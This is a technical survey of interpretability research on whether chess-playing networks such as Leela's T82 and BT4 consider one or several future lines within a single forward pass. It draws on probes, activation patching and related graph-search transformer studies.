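# Whether neural networks trained on games consider several lines of play or only one

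## The question, the networks and the tools

A conventional chess program chooses its move by search. It tries moves and replies on an internal board and compares the resulting positions. Some neural networks play strong chess without a separate program trying out moves for them. Such a network takes in a position and returns a move after a single run from input to output, called a forward pass. Since 2024, researchers have been studying the internals of these networks to find out whether they work through future moves during a forward pass and, if so, whether they consider several continuations or only one. Most of the evidence on chess comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine built around a neural network.

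### A position with two candidate moves

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes a puzzle in which Black has 36 legal moves. Leela's network gives a probability of 36.0% to a queen sacrifice, which captures on b1 with check, and 36.1% to b5, a quiet pawn advance. The sacrifice wins by force. White takes the queen, and a black rook moves to a1 with checkmate. The pawn move loses. Stockfish, usually considered the strongest chess engine, evaluates the resulting position as about four pawns worse for Black.

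A network could prefer the queen move without computing anything about the future. It may have learned that a queen capture next to a cornered king, with rooks behind it, tends to be good, and score the move on that pattern alone. Or it may follow the sacrifice as far as the mate and stop there. One line is enough in this position, because no other move can beat checkmate. When neither move ends the game so clearly, the network would have to compare them by following each some way forward, evaluating the two resulting positions, and choosing the move that leads to the better one. Any of these procedures could rank the queen capture first, so the chosen move alone does not show which one the network used.

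Chess players and programmers picture the possibilities as a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. A line of play, or continuation, is one path down the tree, with the two sides moving in turn. The principal variation is the path on which both sides play their best moves. Lines that begin with different first moves are separate branches, and a candidate move is a first move to which the network gives noticeable probability. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) needed positions with two candidate moves and set a probability threshold of 0.3 for each, which the two black moves above would meet. The tree grows quickly. If every position offered 36 moves, there would be 46,656 lines three moves long.

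"Move" in that sentence means one turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or a ply. Cruz counts this way, as do Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In the puzzle above, the queen's capture is the first move, White's recapture is the second and the rook's mate is the third, although a chess player would call it a mate in two. The player who has to choose now makes the odd-numbered moves, so the third move is that player's second turn. The opponent makes the even-numbered moves.

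### The engine and the network inside it

Leela as people normally run it has two parts, and only the first, the network, matters for the question. The network has a shared body and separate output stages, called heads. The policy head turns a position into a probability for each legal move, and researchers who use only this output speak of the policy network. The value head turns the same position into the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for the player to move. A third head estimates how long the game will last. In the queen-sacrifice puzzle, Black can force mate, but the value head gave Black an 8.3% chance of winning and an 81.1% chance of losing.

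The second part is a program that calls the network on many future positions, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. Sandmann and colleagues set out how it runs. The program stores three numbers for each move it has met in the tree: the probability P that the policy head gave it, the number of visits N it has had so far, and the average Q of all the evaluations made further down that branch. Starting from the root, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

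Q + c · P · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N)

where c is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy head liked and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the visits add up. On reaching a position it has not evaluated yet, the program runs the network there once and passes the value back up the path, switching the sign at every turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. At the end the engine plays the move with the most visits.

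This external search considers many lines by construction. To study whether the network also does so by itself, researchers switch the search off and use a single forward pass. The network still plays far better than most amateurs. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only a Leela policy network, slightly smaller than the one they studied, and reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600. Sandmann and colleagues put the network itself on Lichess and recorded lower ratings, from 2099 in blitz to 2306 in bullet. Their bot played only other bots and picked its first five moves partly at random, so the two sets of ratings are not directly comparable.

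A program can also choose a move by trying each legal move in turn, running the value head on each resulting position, and playing the move with the best result. This gives stronger play than the policy head does, but it is a search one move deep, carried out outside the network with one forward pass per legal move. The experiments on look-ahead use the policy head, so any look-ahead has to happen within a single forward pass.

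### How the network turns a position into a move

The Leela network that researchers have studied most is T82 (T82-768x15x24h). It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its full name gives its dimensions, which are 768 numbers for each square, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads per layer. T82 processes 64 tokens, one for each square of the board, whereas a language model's tokens are words or pieces of words.

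1. Each square receives a list of numbers that records which of the twelve kinds of piece, if any, stands on it. Further numbers carry castling rights and similar facts, and 64 more mark the squares that some piece could reach from this one in a single move. A learned linear map turns the list into 768 numbers. The board always faces the player to move, so the network has no need to learn White and Black separately.
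2. In each layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares. A head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much the one takes over from the other. That makes 4,096 weights per head and about 1.5 million across the 360 heads of the network. A small feed-forward network then processes each square separately. The layer adds its results to what the square already held, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.
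3. After the last layer the policy head computes two vectors for each square, one for the square as the start of a move (its source) and one for the square as the end of a move (its target). The score of a move from square i to square j is the product of the two: score(i → j) = source vector of i · target vector of j.
4. The head discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities that sum to one.

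Information can flow between any two squares in either direction, whereas in a typical language model each token can draw only on earlier ones. The network's fifteen layers run once, in order, so it must compute anything about later moves in that single pass.

The third step shaped most of the experiments. The score of a move depends only on the final activations (the numbers inside the network) at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. In the running example used by Jenner and colleagues, White plays a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives mate. The future rook move can raise the score of the knight move only if information about it reaches g6 or the knight's starting square. Researchers can therefore look for a future move at particular squares and for its influence along particular routes. Jenner and colleagues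 guessed that the network also stores future moves on those moves' own squares, and built their tests around that guess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) connects this way of scoring moves to a parallel treatment of candidate moves. The value head of T82 instead compresses the activations of all 64 squares into one vector and computes its three probabilities from that.

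Jenner and colleagues and Cruz give T82 about 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for what they identify as the same network. The original network takes the current position and the seven before it as input. Jenner and colleagues wanted to alter positions by hand without inventing a history for each, so they fine-tuned the network until it gave the same output with or without a history. They report no loss of strength. Cruz used that version, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original. Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a later and larger network. It also has 15 layers, but 32 heads in each, and 191 million parameters according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). Both networks belong to the line of designs described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026).

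### What the policy head learned to imitate

Leela's training data come from games that the engine played against itself with its search running. For every position in these games the program recorded how the search had divided its visits among the legal moves. The policy head learns to reproduce those proportions. If t(a) is the share of visits that move a received and p(a) the probability the network gives it, training pushes down the cross-entropy

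loss = −Σ t(a) · log p(a)

which reaches its minimum when p equals t for every move. T82 did not generate its own data: Jenner and colleagues report that it learned from the searches of an earlier model. *Beyond Search-Imitation* describes the same arrangement for BT4, a network that copies the statistics of searches and does not itself search during training. This makes the question about internal search a real one. The network received the results of millions of searches, and nothing in its training told it how to get them. It might have come to approximate a search inside its layers, or it might have found cheaper ways to guess where a search would end up.

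The same target makes the network's probabilities poor evidence about lines of play. If the search gave 60% of its visits to one move and 40% to another, a network that gives probabilities of 60/40 has a loss of 0.67. One that gives 90/10 has a loss of 0.98, although it puts the same move first. The loss therefore trains the network to spread its probability whenever the search spread its visits. Searches spread their visits for several reasons. Two moves may be about equally good. The search also visits some moves merely because it has rarely tried them, and in training games the program adds random noise at the root to make the search explore more. The search stops once further visits barely change the proportions, even if the visits are still divided between moves.

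A network can split its probability evenly between two moves without looking ahead. Suppose it has learned to recognise a type of position from the pattern on the board, and the search preferred a capture in half of the training examples of that type and a retreat in the other half. If the network cannot tell the two halves apart, giving each move a probability of 50% minimises its loss.

The queen sacrifice shows another possible cause of a divided output. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on a group of puzzles in which the correct move does not rank first in the network's output. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. If this puzzle is typical of the group, a network that matched its training target would have given the pawn advance almost no probability, and the 36/36 split is the network's own error. Lin and colleagues found a similar case in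 BT4. In one position White can mate immediately by taking on h7 with the queen, but the network gives that move 28.8%, a pawn capture on g7 35.8% and a queen capture on d7 26.1%. If the network had worked out all three lines and compared them, the mate should have received nearly all the probability. The percentages don't show whether the network missed the mate or registered it and gave it too little weight.

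### Looking inside and intervening

To get further, researchers have to examine the activations. Three techniques do most of the work in chess.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one particular fact from a network's activations, such as the square on which the third move will land. The network stays fixed during this training. If the probe succeeds on positions outside its training data, the activations contain the fact in a form that is easy to extract. However, a probe with enough capacity could compute the answer from the position of the pieces, so researchers train an identical probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the two probes' performance. A harder problem is that the activations can contain information that plays no part in the choice of move. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene in its computation.

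Activation patching is such an intervention. The researcher runs the network on the original position, then on a slightly altered one, and saves the activations from both runs. The researcher then runs the network on the original position again, but replaces a single activation, such as that of square h4 after layer 10, with its value from the altered position. The rest of the pass continues as usual. If the probability of the correct move falls sharply, the replaced activation carried information the network needed. Repeating this for every square and layer shows which squares hold the important information at each layer.

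The alteration has to be subtle, because a crude one, such as removing a queen, would change activations everywhere and reveal nothing about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates for each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square. To find changes that matter but look unimportant on a superficial reading of the board, they kept only those that pushed the network's probability for the best move below 10% while barely affecting a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. In the example with the knight on g6, the change was on h6, on the file along which the rook gives mate.

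Patching studies report their effects in log odds. For a move with probability p, the log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). At 50% this is log(1), or 0. At 13% it is log(0.13/0.87), or about −1.9. A fall from 50% to 13% is therefore a drop of about 1.9, close to the average effect that Jenner and colleagues measured on the target square of the third move. The scale lets researchers average over positions in which the network initially gave the move different probabilities. The same drop of 1.9 takes a move from 90% to about 57%, and from 5% to below 1%.

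Changes in log odds need careful interpretation when there are two candidate moves, because probabilities sum to one. If the two moves share all the probability and an intervention lowers the first from 50% to 13%, the second rises from 50% to 87%. The second move's log odds increase by 1.9 whether or not the intervention affected any computation about that move.

In ablation, a cruder method than patching, the researcher sets part of the network to zero and measures the damage. The part can be the whole output of an attention head or just one of the 4,096 weights in a head, such as the weight with which the target square of the first move draws on the target square of the third. Zeroing a single weight tests one route between two squares. But the network may never produce a zero there in normal play, in which case a drop in performance could just mean that the researcher has broken something.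 Jenner and colleagues guard against this by also zeroing other weights, in one experiment all the remaining 4,095 in the same head, and comparing the damage. Patching avoids the unnatural zero because its replacement values come from a real position. However, Cruz points out that patching picks up direct effects and can miss information that the network has spread over several components.

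## What would show that a network considers several lines

To show that a network considers several lines, researchers need evidence from probes and interventions that it represents future moves on at least two branches. They also need to know what the network does with those moves. The possibilities are easier to tell apart in a small game tree.

### Five ways to arrive at the same move

White has two serious first moves, A and B, and Black has one sensible reply to each. White's next move, the third in the line, is A3 after A and B3 after B. All four white moves land on different squares. The network plays A, and at least five procedures could produce that choice.

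- Pattern recognition: the network scores A and B on features of the current position and computes neither A3 nor B3.
- One line: the network follows A as far as A3 and uses the result to score A. B gets its score from patterns alone.
- Replacement: the network follows B first, drops it because it fails some fixed standard (it loses a piece, say), and follows A in later layers.
- Several lines held: the network represents A3 and B3 at the same time, but the outcomes of the two lines do not decide between A and B.
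- Internal search: the network follows both lines, evaluates where each one ends, and plays A because its line ends better.

Internal search can be parallel or serial. A network would be searching serially if it followed line B, stored the result, then followed line A and compared the two. If it only replaced the first line with the second, it would have no result from the first left to compare. A network might also hold several lines without using them to choose a move. Leela, for example, could represent likely continuations for its other two heads to use.

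### What each account predicts

In the table, disrupting a move means patching or ablating the activations that seem to represent it. "No specific effect" means the disruption does no more damage than an equally large change elsewhere in the network would.

| Account | Reading B3 with a probe | Disrupting B3 | Disrupting A3 | Disrupting one or both and watching the value head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
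| Pattern recognition | No better than for an unrelated move | No specific effect | No specific effect | No specific effect |
| One line | No better than for an unrelated move | No specific effect | A falls; B takes over only if patterns already ranked it second | Falls with A3; B3 makes no difference |
| Replacement | Works in early layers, fails in later ones | An effect in early layers only | A falls; the network can return to B only if enough layers remain | Late in the network, only A3 matters |
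| Several lines held | Works in the same layers as for A3 | No consistent effect on the choice | No consistent switch to B | May fall with either; the two falls roughly add up |
| Internal search | Works, in the same layers as for A3 or in different ones | B falls, A stays first | The network switches to B if B's line is the best one left | Stays high while one good line remains, falls when both are gone |

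None of the four tests is enough by itself. A probe might find B3 because it is a conspicuous move, such as a rook move to an open file, whether or not the network connects it with B. So B3 should be a move that only makes sense after B, and the probe should do better on it than on a decoy. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar control on networks that find paths through graphs. On short paths, the activations before the output carried 7.6 times as much information about a correct branch that the network did not choose as about an unrelated decoy. On long paths, where the same network was right only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. A chess version would need an engine to supply the correct B3. Jenner and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only puzzles with a single best line, so their probe provides no evidence about a second branch.

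Disrupting B3 requires a control too. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Filan asked Jenner whether researchers could delete what the probe had found from the activations. Jenner answered that this often spoils the network's play, but that random changes do similar damage. Probabilities also sum to one, so lowering B's probability raises the total for the other moves, and comparing A with a third candidate move, C, helps account for this. Suppose the network gives A 50%, B 25%, C 20% and all other moves 5%, and disrupting B3 lowers B to 5%. If nothing else has changed, the other moves share the freed probability in proportion. A rises to 63% and C to 25%, so A is still 2.5 times as likely as C. If that ratio changes, the disruption has damaged more than B's line.

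For the third test, Filan suggested a position with two checkmates, one that a knight move prepares and one that a rook move prepares. The network prefers the knight move. A researcher would block the future knight mate inside the network and see whether the network switches to the rook move. A switch would suggest that it considers both lines, but a network that follows only one line could also switch, because it may have ranked the rook move second by pattern recognition alone. The researcher would therefore have to block the rook mate as well. If the rook move then falls behind a third move, its score depended on the mate it prepares.

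The value head's output can show how the network combines the lines. Suppose A's line gives White a 90% chance of winning, B's line 85%, and anything else 30%. A network that uses the value of the better line should output 90% normally, 85% with A3 disrupted, 90% with B3 disrupted, and 30% with both disrupted. A network that averages the two lines would output 87.5% normally and 57.5% with A3 disrupted. Jenner told Filan that an informal, unpublished trial on a few puzzles had matched the pattern for using the better line.

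That pattern has a simpler explanation when the evaluation is close to certainty. Suppose two cues on the board each add 3 to the log odds of winning, so that the network outputs 99.8% with both cues, 95% with one, and 50% with neither. The percentages make it look as if either line were enough, but the network has only added up two cues. In log odds, removing each cue lowers the evaluation by 3. If the network instead took the better of two equally good lines, removing one would not lower the evaluation, and removing the other as well would cause the whole fall. It therefore makes sense to run this test on the log-odds scale, preferably in positions that are good but not yet won.

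### A transformer that finds paths in trees

In chess nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it is useful to try such tests on a network whose task has a known solution. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a small transformer trained to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 nodes, and no node has more than two children. The input lists the tree's edges in the form parent–child, then names a goal (a node without children) and the root. The network outputs the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. To get the first step right, it has to compute which of the root's children leads to the goal in a single forward pass. The network has 6 layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

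The network works backwards from the goal. The first layer copies each parent's name onto the child's token, so that one token holds the whole edge, and copies the goal to the last token of the input. Each later layer looks up the edge that ends at the current node and fetches the parent. The network climbs one level per layer after the first, so it can climb at most five levels in six layers.

Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with causal scrubbing, a strict form of patching. If the head in layer 4 fetches the node three levels above the goal, its outputs on any two trees with the same node in that position should be interchangeable. They swapped outputs this way layer by layer, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

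For longer paths, the network builds several pieces of the path at the same time. At tokens that carry no information it still needs, such as commas, it starts from other nodes of the tree and climbs from each by the same method. Suppose that at the last token the network has worked back from the goal G to C and then B, while at a comma it has built the piece that runs from A through E to B. Both pieces contain B, so a late layer can copy the comma's piece to the last token, extending the path there back to A in one step.

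Two checks support this account. A probe on these spare tokens after layer 4 recovered the predicted pieces with an F1 score of about 93 out of 100, a measure that combines the share of reported edges that are right with the share of actual edges found. Replacing the spare tokens' activations with those from another tree made no difference up to a path length of four, made very little at five, and clearly hurt performance beyond that. The pieces do not fully explain the network's behavior on long paths. The last two layers also raise the probability of children of the current node that have children of their own, a rule of thumb based on looking one step ahead.

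The network holds several sub-paths at once, but it never compares them. It sets most of their starting points before it has any information about the goal, which comes later in the input. Each spare token tends to start from the same node in tree after tree, unless that node has no children or has not yet appeared in the list. A probe that finds several continuations in a chess network could likewise be detecting lines that the network does not compare. In the patching experiment, disrupting the sub-paths had no effect on short paths because the network did not need them. Similarly, a chess network may still represent B3 even if disrupting it has no effect in an easy position.

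### What fifteen layers allow

The chess network T82 has 15 layers. If each move in a line took one layer, the network could follow at most five three-move lines one after another, with no layers left for reading the board or comparing results. A single pass therefore couldn't try thousands of lines in turn, the way a conventional engine does.

The network has much more capacity for parallel work within a layer than for sequential work across layers. Each layer updates 49,152 numbers across the 64 squares, and its attention heads work simultaneously, so following a second line on other squares and through other heads requires no extra layers. If T82 considers more than a handful of lines, it must process most of them in parallel.

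The network may be able to look more than fifteen moves ahead. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) studies small transformers that are given a directed graph without loops, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path between them. In a trained six-layer network, each node's token collects the set of nodes reachable from that node, and every layer can merge two such sets. If node 1 leads to 3 and node 3 leads to 5, the next layer records that 1 leads to 5. The sets can double in size with each layer, and the network does this for all nodes at once. Reconstructing the computation on 2,000 inputs revealed this method in the trained networks but not in an untrained one.

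In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that for every k ≥ 3 there is a k-layer transformer that checks, before it takes a step in a graph, what it can reach within 1 + 2^(k−3) further steps. That is 9 steps for six layers and 4,097 for fifteen. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but their proof that training finds the right weights covers only a two-layer network, which writes out its search step by step.

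The same approach is harder in chess than in these graphs. A path from node 3 to node 5 is valid however one got to node 3, so shorter paths can be joined into longer ones. In chess, whether a rook can reach h4 on the third move depends on how the first two moves changed the board. A winning line also has to work against every reply, while a path only has to exist. Finally, the graph networks receive every node and edge as input and have a place for each. A chess network receives only one position and would have to construct the later ones, which soon outnumber its 64 squares.

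Even if a network has room for several lines, training may not teach it to consider them. The graph networks learned to search only when their training examples made shortcuts useless. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, where the goal is usually one or two steps away, had low accuracy when the goal was five steps away, although it had seen such cases in training. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger networks did no better. Leela learned from ordinary games, in which pattern recognition is often enough.

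### Networks that hold several search frontiers at once

Later work has looked for parallel search in networks that run several times before they answer. In a method called Coconut, the network does not write out its intermediate steps in words. It feeds its last activation vector back in as the next input, and researchers call such a vector a continuous thought. A vector can combine several options where a word has to name one. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that two layers are enough to search a graph this way. In their construction the vector after c steps is

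t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all nodes v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start and u_v is the vector that stands for node v. Each pass adds the neighbours of everything found so far, and the answer is whichever of two candidate nodes turns up in the sum. *MUX* (2026) contains a similar existence proof for another kind of continuous token.

Zhu and colleagues also trained such a network from scratch. It solved nearly all problems of three to four steps, compared with about 75% for a network of the same size that wrote out its steps and 83% for one with 12 layers. At the fourth step, the average attention score was 2.23 for edges on the path to the answer, 0.61 for edges starting at the boundary of the explored region, and 0.12 for edges out of reach. The training examples had shown only the correct path, so the network seems to have learned to attend to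 other branches without being taught to. But the evidence about branches comes only from observing attention and similarity between vectors. The researchers did not remove a branch to see what depended on it.

Interventions on a related network gave evidence against the idea that it considers several lines. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 with Coconut and found the same signs of a widening search, but they also found them in a control network that has fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back vectors. When they removed the continuous thoughts, accuracy on the graph problems fell from 98.0% to 97.8%. They also point out that a network that holds several lines must hold wrong ones alongside the right one, but in their measurements the probability on candidate nodes closely tracked the probability on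 the correct nodes. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that a different method spreads its evidence over three to four solution paths for school arithmetic problems. This result also measures only what the vectors encode, which doesn't show that the network uses those paths to reach its answer.

The two Coconut results may both be right, since one network was trained on the task from scratch and the other started as a language model. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) finds signs of several simultaneous candidates only in networks trained from scratch, whose success depended on the width of their vectors rather than the number of layers. Language models adapted to the method either settled on one candidate or found a shortcut. Leela's network was also trained from scratch, which makes it a little more plausible that it considers several lines at once, though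 it has only one pass and must choose a move against an opponent.

### Whether look-ahead needs a comparison

One could argue, without any of these tests, that a network that looks ahead must be comparing lines. No line is certain to happen, so the only reason to work one out is to decide between moves. Training rewards the network only for its output, so it would have no use for lines it worked out but didn't compare.

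Jenner told Filan that the network might start from an attractive future move, such as a checkmate, and look for a present move that prepares it. In the example from the first section, it would start with the rook giving mate on h4, find that a black pawn has to go to g6 first, and arrive at the knight move that draws the pawn there. It would then have used a future move to choose the present one while following only one line. The other possibility, Jenner said, is that the network goes through several present moves and evaluates each by its best follow-ups. The experiments by Jenner and colleagues do not distinguish between the two, and their paper lists the comparison of lines among the things they did not test.

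The tree network shows that a network can look ahead without comparing outcomes. It looks up to five steps ahead by working backwards from the goal to the root. Every node has only one parent, so it never has to choose between branches, as it would if it started from the root. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains this for the same kind of task. Working backwards is harder in chess, because several first moves may prepare the same mate and the opponent can avoid it. A chess network that worked this way would still need to pick a target, which familiar patterns could supply, and to check the opponent's reply.

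A network can also use a single line as a check, playing it if it ends in mate and otherwise choosing the move that looks best. Or it may have learned a whole combination as one multi-move pattern, in which case it represents the later moves without comparing different lines.

The argument from purpose is stronger where no line wins outright. Suppose A wins a pawn and B, after a less obvious third move, wins a rook. A network that follows only A finds that it works and plays it. To choose B for the right reason, the network has to work out both lines and compare a pawn with a rook. Training rewards this, since the searches Leela learned from would have given B most of their visits. But many of the graph networks never learned to search larger graphs, even though training rewarded searching. A network has least need to compare lines in puzzles that end in a forced mate, which are convenient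 for experiments because the correct line is beyond dispute.

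## Evidence that a chess network looks ahead along one line

In 2024 Jenner and colleagues published the first evidence that Leela's network uses specific future moves to choose the current one. Their experiments follow a single line in each chess puzzle, the principal variation. Cruz later extended them to lines of up to seven moves.

### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from human games. In each puzzle the player to move has an advantage that only one move preserves. Lichess also supplies the principal variation, which is at least three moves long. In a post about the work of Jenner and colleagues, Jenner recalls that early results on ordinary tactics puzzles were noisy and the effects often small, probably because pattern matching was enough to solve many of them. The results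 became clearer once the researchers dropped every puzzle that a much weaker network could solve. For this they used the same network with 390,000 parameters that helped them choose altered boards. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The small network gives none of the player's moves in the principal variation more than 10%.
- Leela's network gives each of those moves at least 50%.
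- The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

Leela has to solve the puzzle so that the researchers know which line to look for. A network that fails may be following any of many wrong lines. The reply has to be predictable because a different reply would often call for a different third move. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met all three conditions. Cruz, who reused these puzzles, gives the cut-offs for the small network as 5% and 70% instead of 10% and 50%.

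The selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved there. The effects Jenner and colleagues found are generally much stronger in these puzzles than in the rest.

Activation patching also needs an altered board for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues accepted only boards that cut Leela's probability for the best move below 10% but lowered that move's log odds in the small network by at most 0.2. They rejected changes that made the position noticeably better for the player, because these often just introduce a better move, such as capturing a queen. They then chose the remaining board that changed the small network's probabilities least. Leela may not need look-ahead to detect a change that hardly affects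 the small network, since a larger network can also learn subtler patterns.

### The target square of the third move

In the puzzle where White plays a knight to g6, the square where patching does the most damage changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is h6, in the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will give mate on the third move, and in the late layers it is g6. The effects on h6 and g6 follow from the set-up, because the two input boards differ only on h6 and the policy head scores the knight move from g6 and the knight's starting square. But the policy head doesn't use h4 to score the knight move, so something on h4 must have influenced that score earlier in the pass.

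Averaged over all puzzles, patching the target square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, then took the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average. A drop of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to 13%, while a drop of 0.55 takes it from 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because the most damaging other square can differ from puzzle to puzzle, whereas the solution fixes the third move's target in advance. The interventions affected the value head's probability of winning in much the same way, as expected, since the two heads share a body.

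The averages hide a lot of variation. Jenner told Filan that the effects are large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none. The researchers looked at some of these puzzles and found reasonable explanations for many, though Jenner conceded that these might not convince readers. He guesses that the network always looks ahead to some extent but sometimes chooses its move from patterns alone. In a reply to a comment on his post, he adds that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles.

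### Heads that connect present and future moves

If information at h4 affects the score of the knight move, some part of the network must move it to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn and found that one head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), mattered far more on average than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights is the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example). The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time".

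Zeroing this single weight lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The result is also consistent with the order in which the squares matter, since the third move's target square is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target square matters most after layer 12.

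In most puzzles, however, zeroing the weight has an effect of less than 1.5, so the network either has other routes for the information or does not need it. The comparison also reverses in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, with more damage from zeroing the other 4,095 weights than from zeroing the one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different function in these puzzles.

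Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's, and called them piece-movement heads. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could pass on information about which squares it would attack from there.

To test this, the researchers took puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move. In all attention heads for the type of piece that makes the third move, they zeroed the weights through which other squares receive information from that move's target square. They kept the weight linking the target to the piece's starting square, so the network could still register the move but not its consequences. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other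 piece types, or for a random square, had little effect.

The comparison with other pieces is more informative because it uses the same square and changes only the type of movement. It suggests that the network treats the square as if the future piece already stood there. But the intervention removes many weights in heads throughout the network, and Jenner and colleagues note that these heads probably also have simpler functions unrelated to look-ahead.

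### Reading the third move with a probe

The design of the probe comes from L12H12. An attention head compares two squares by multiplying a vector from one with a vector from the other, and Jenner and colleagues built a probe of the same form. Given the first move's target square t₁, the probability that the third move lands on square y is

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c]

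Here h_y and h_t₁ each contain the 768 activations on one of the two squares after a given layer. The learned matrices U and V reduce each list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The softmax turns the 64 squares' scores into probabilities. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each square's activations separately. Another probe of the same form takes the third move's target square and predicts the square the piece comes from. The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the other 30%.

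The probe's accuracy for the third move's target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time, so even untrained activations contain some useful information about the position. The third move is much easier to extract from the trained network, but this alone doesn't show that the network computed it by looking ahead. A trained network probably also represents attacks and weaknesses around the king better than a random one does, and the probe could combine these into a good guess.

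Jenner told Filan that he would be wary of any claim about mechanism if the probe were the only evidence. The interventions do show that certain squares and weights affect the network's choice of move, but connecting them with look-ahead takes interpretation. Both kinds of evidence point to the same square, which strengthens the case.

### Look-ahead or a pattern several moves long

In the comments on Jenner's post, a reader objected that the network may recognise the whole combination as one pattern. It could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, White covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more examples, it would learn that the move fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4, or if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. A network that had learned this pattern would also need information from h4, so patching that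 square would damage its play in the same way.

The reader expected a network that looks ahead to differ from one that does not on combinations absent from the training data. Only a network that works through the moves would detect an unfamiliar way to block a mate. The reader proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, but leaving one type of combination out of the mate-prediction examples. A network that looks ahead could still find the mate in those combinations by following its own move predictions.

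Jenner replied that there is a continuum between the two. A rule about one mate can extend to the mirrored position, then to other pieces and files, until it resembles a general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads seem to serve the same function in a broad range of positions. The proposed test remained a thought experiment.

### Lines of five and seven moves

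If the network follows a line move by move, the later moves in that line should matter too. To test this, Cruz first sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square, because the network handles a reply differently when it captures the piece that has just moved than when it lands elsewhere on the board. The first move's target square is numbered 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. The prefix M marks puzzles that end in checkmate, and N marks the others.

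For the fifth move, the effect of patching its target square depends on how the last three moves relate to each other. Letters stand for different squares:

| Last three moves | What happens | Example | Effect of patching the last move's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
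| ACC | The player captures the piece with which the opponent has just replied | 11233 | Weak |

The third move shows the same order, with the strongest effect in 112 puzzles and the weakest in 122 puzzles. For the seventh move, ACC still has the weakest effect, but the other two patterns have about equal effects.

L12H12 largely follows this order as well. In 11223 puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's target to those of the first and third moves. In some groups of seven-move puzzles it also carries information from the seventh move's target to the first's, though the effect is small. Cruz concludes that the head responds to a pattern of squares wherever it occurs in the line. This counts against the idea that the network has memorised each combination separately, although a general rule about captures on the same square could produce the same result. The hypothesis also has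 exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, where the head should mainly use the fifth move's target but uses the third's.

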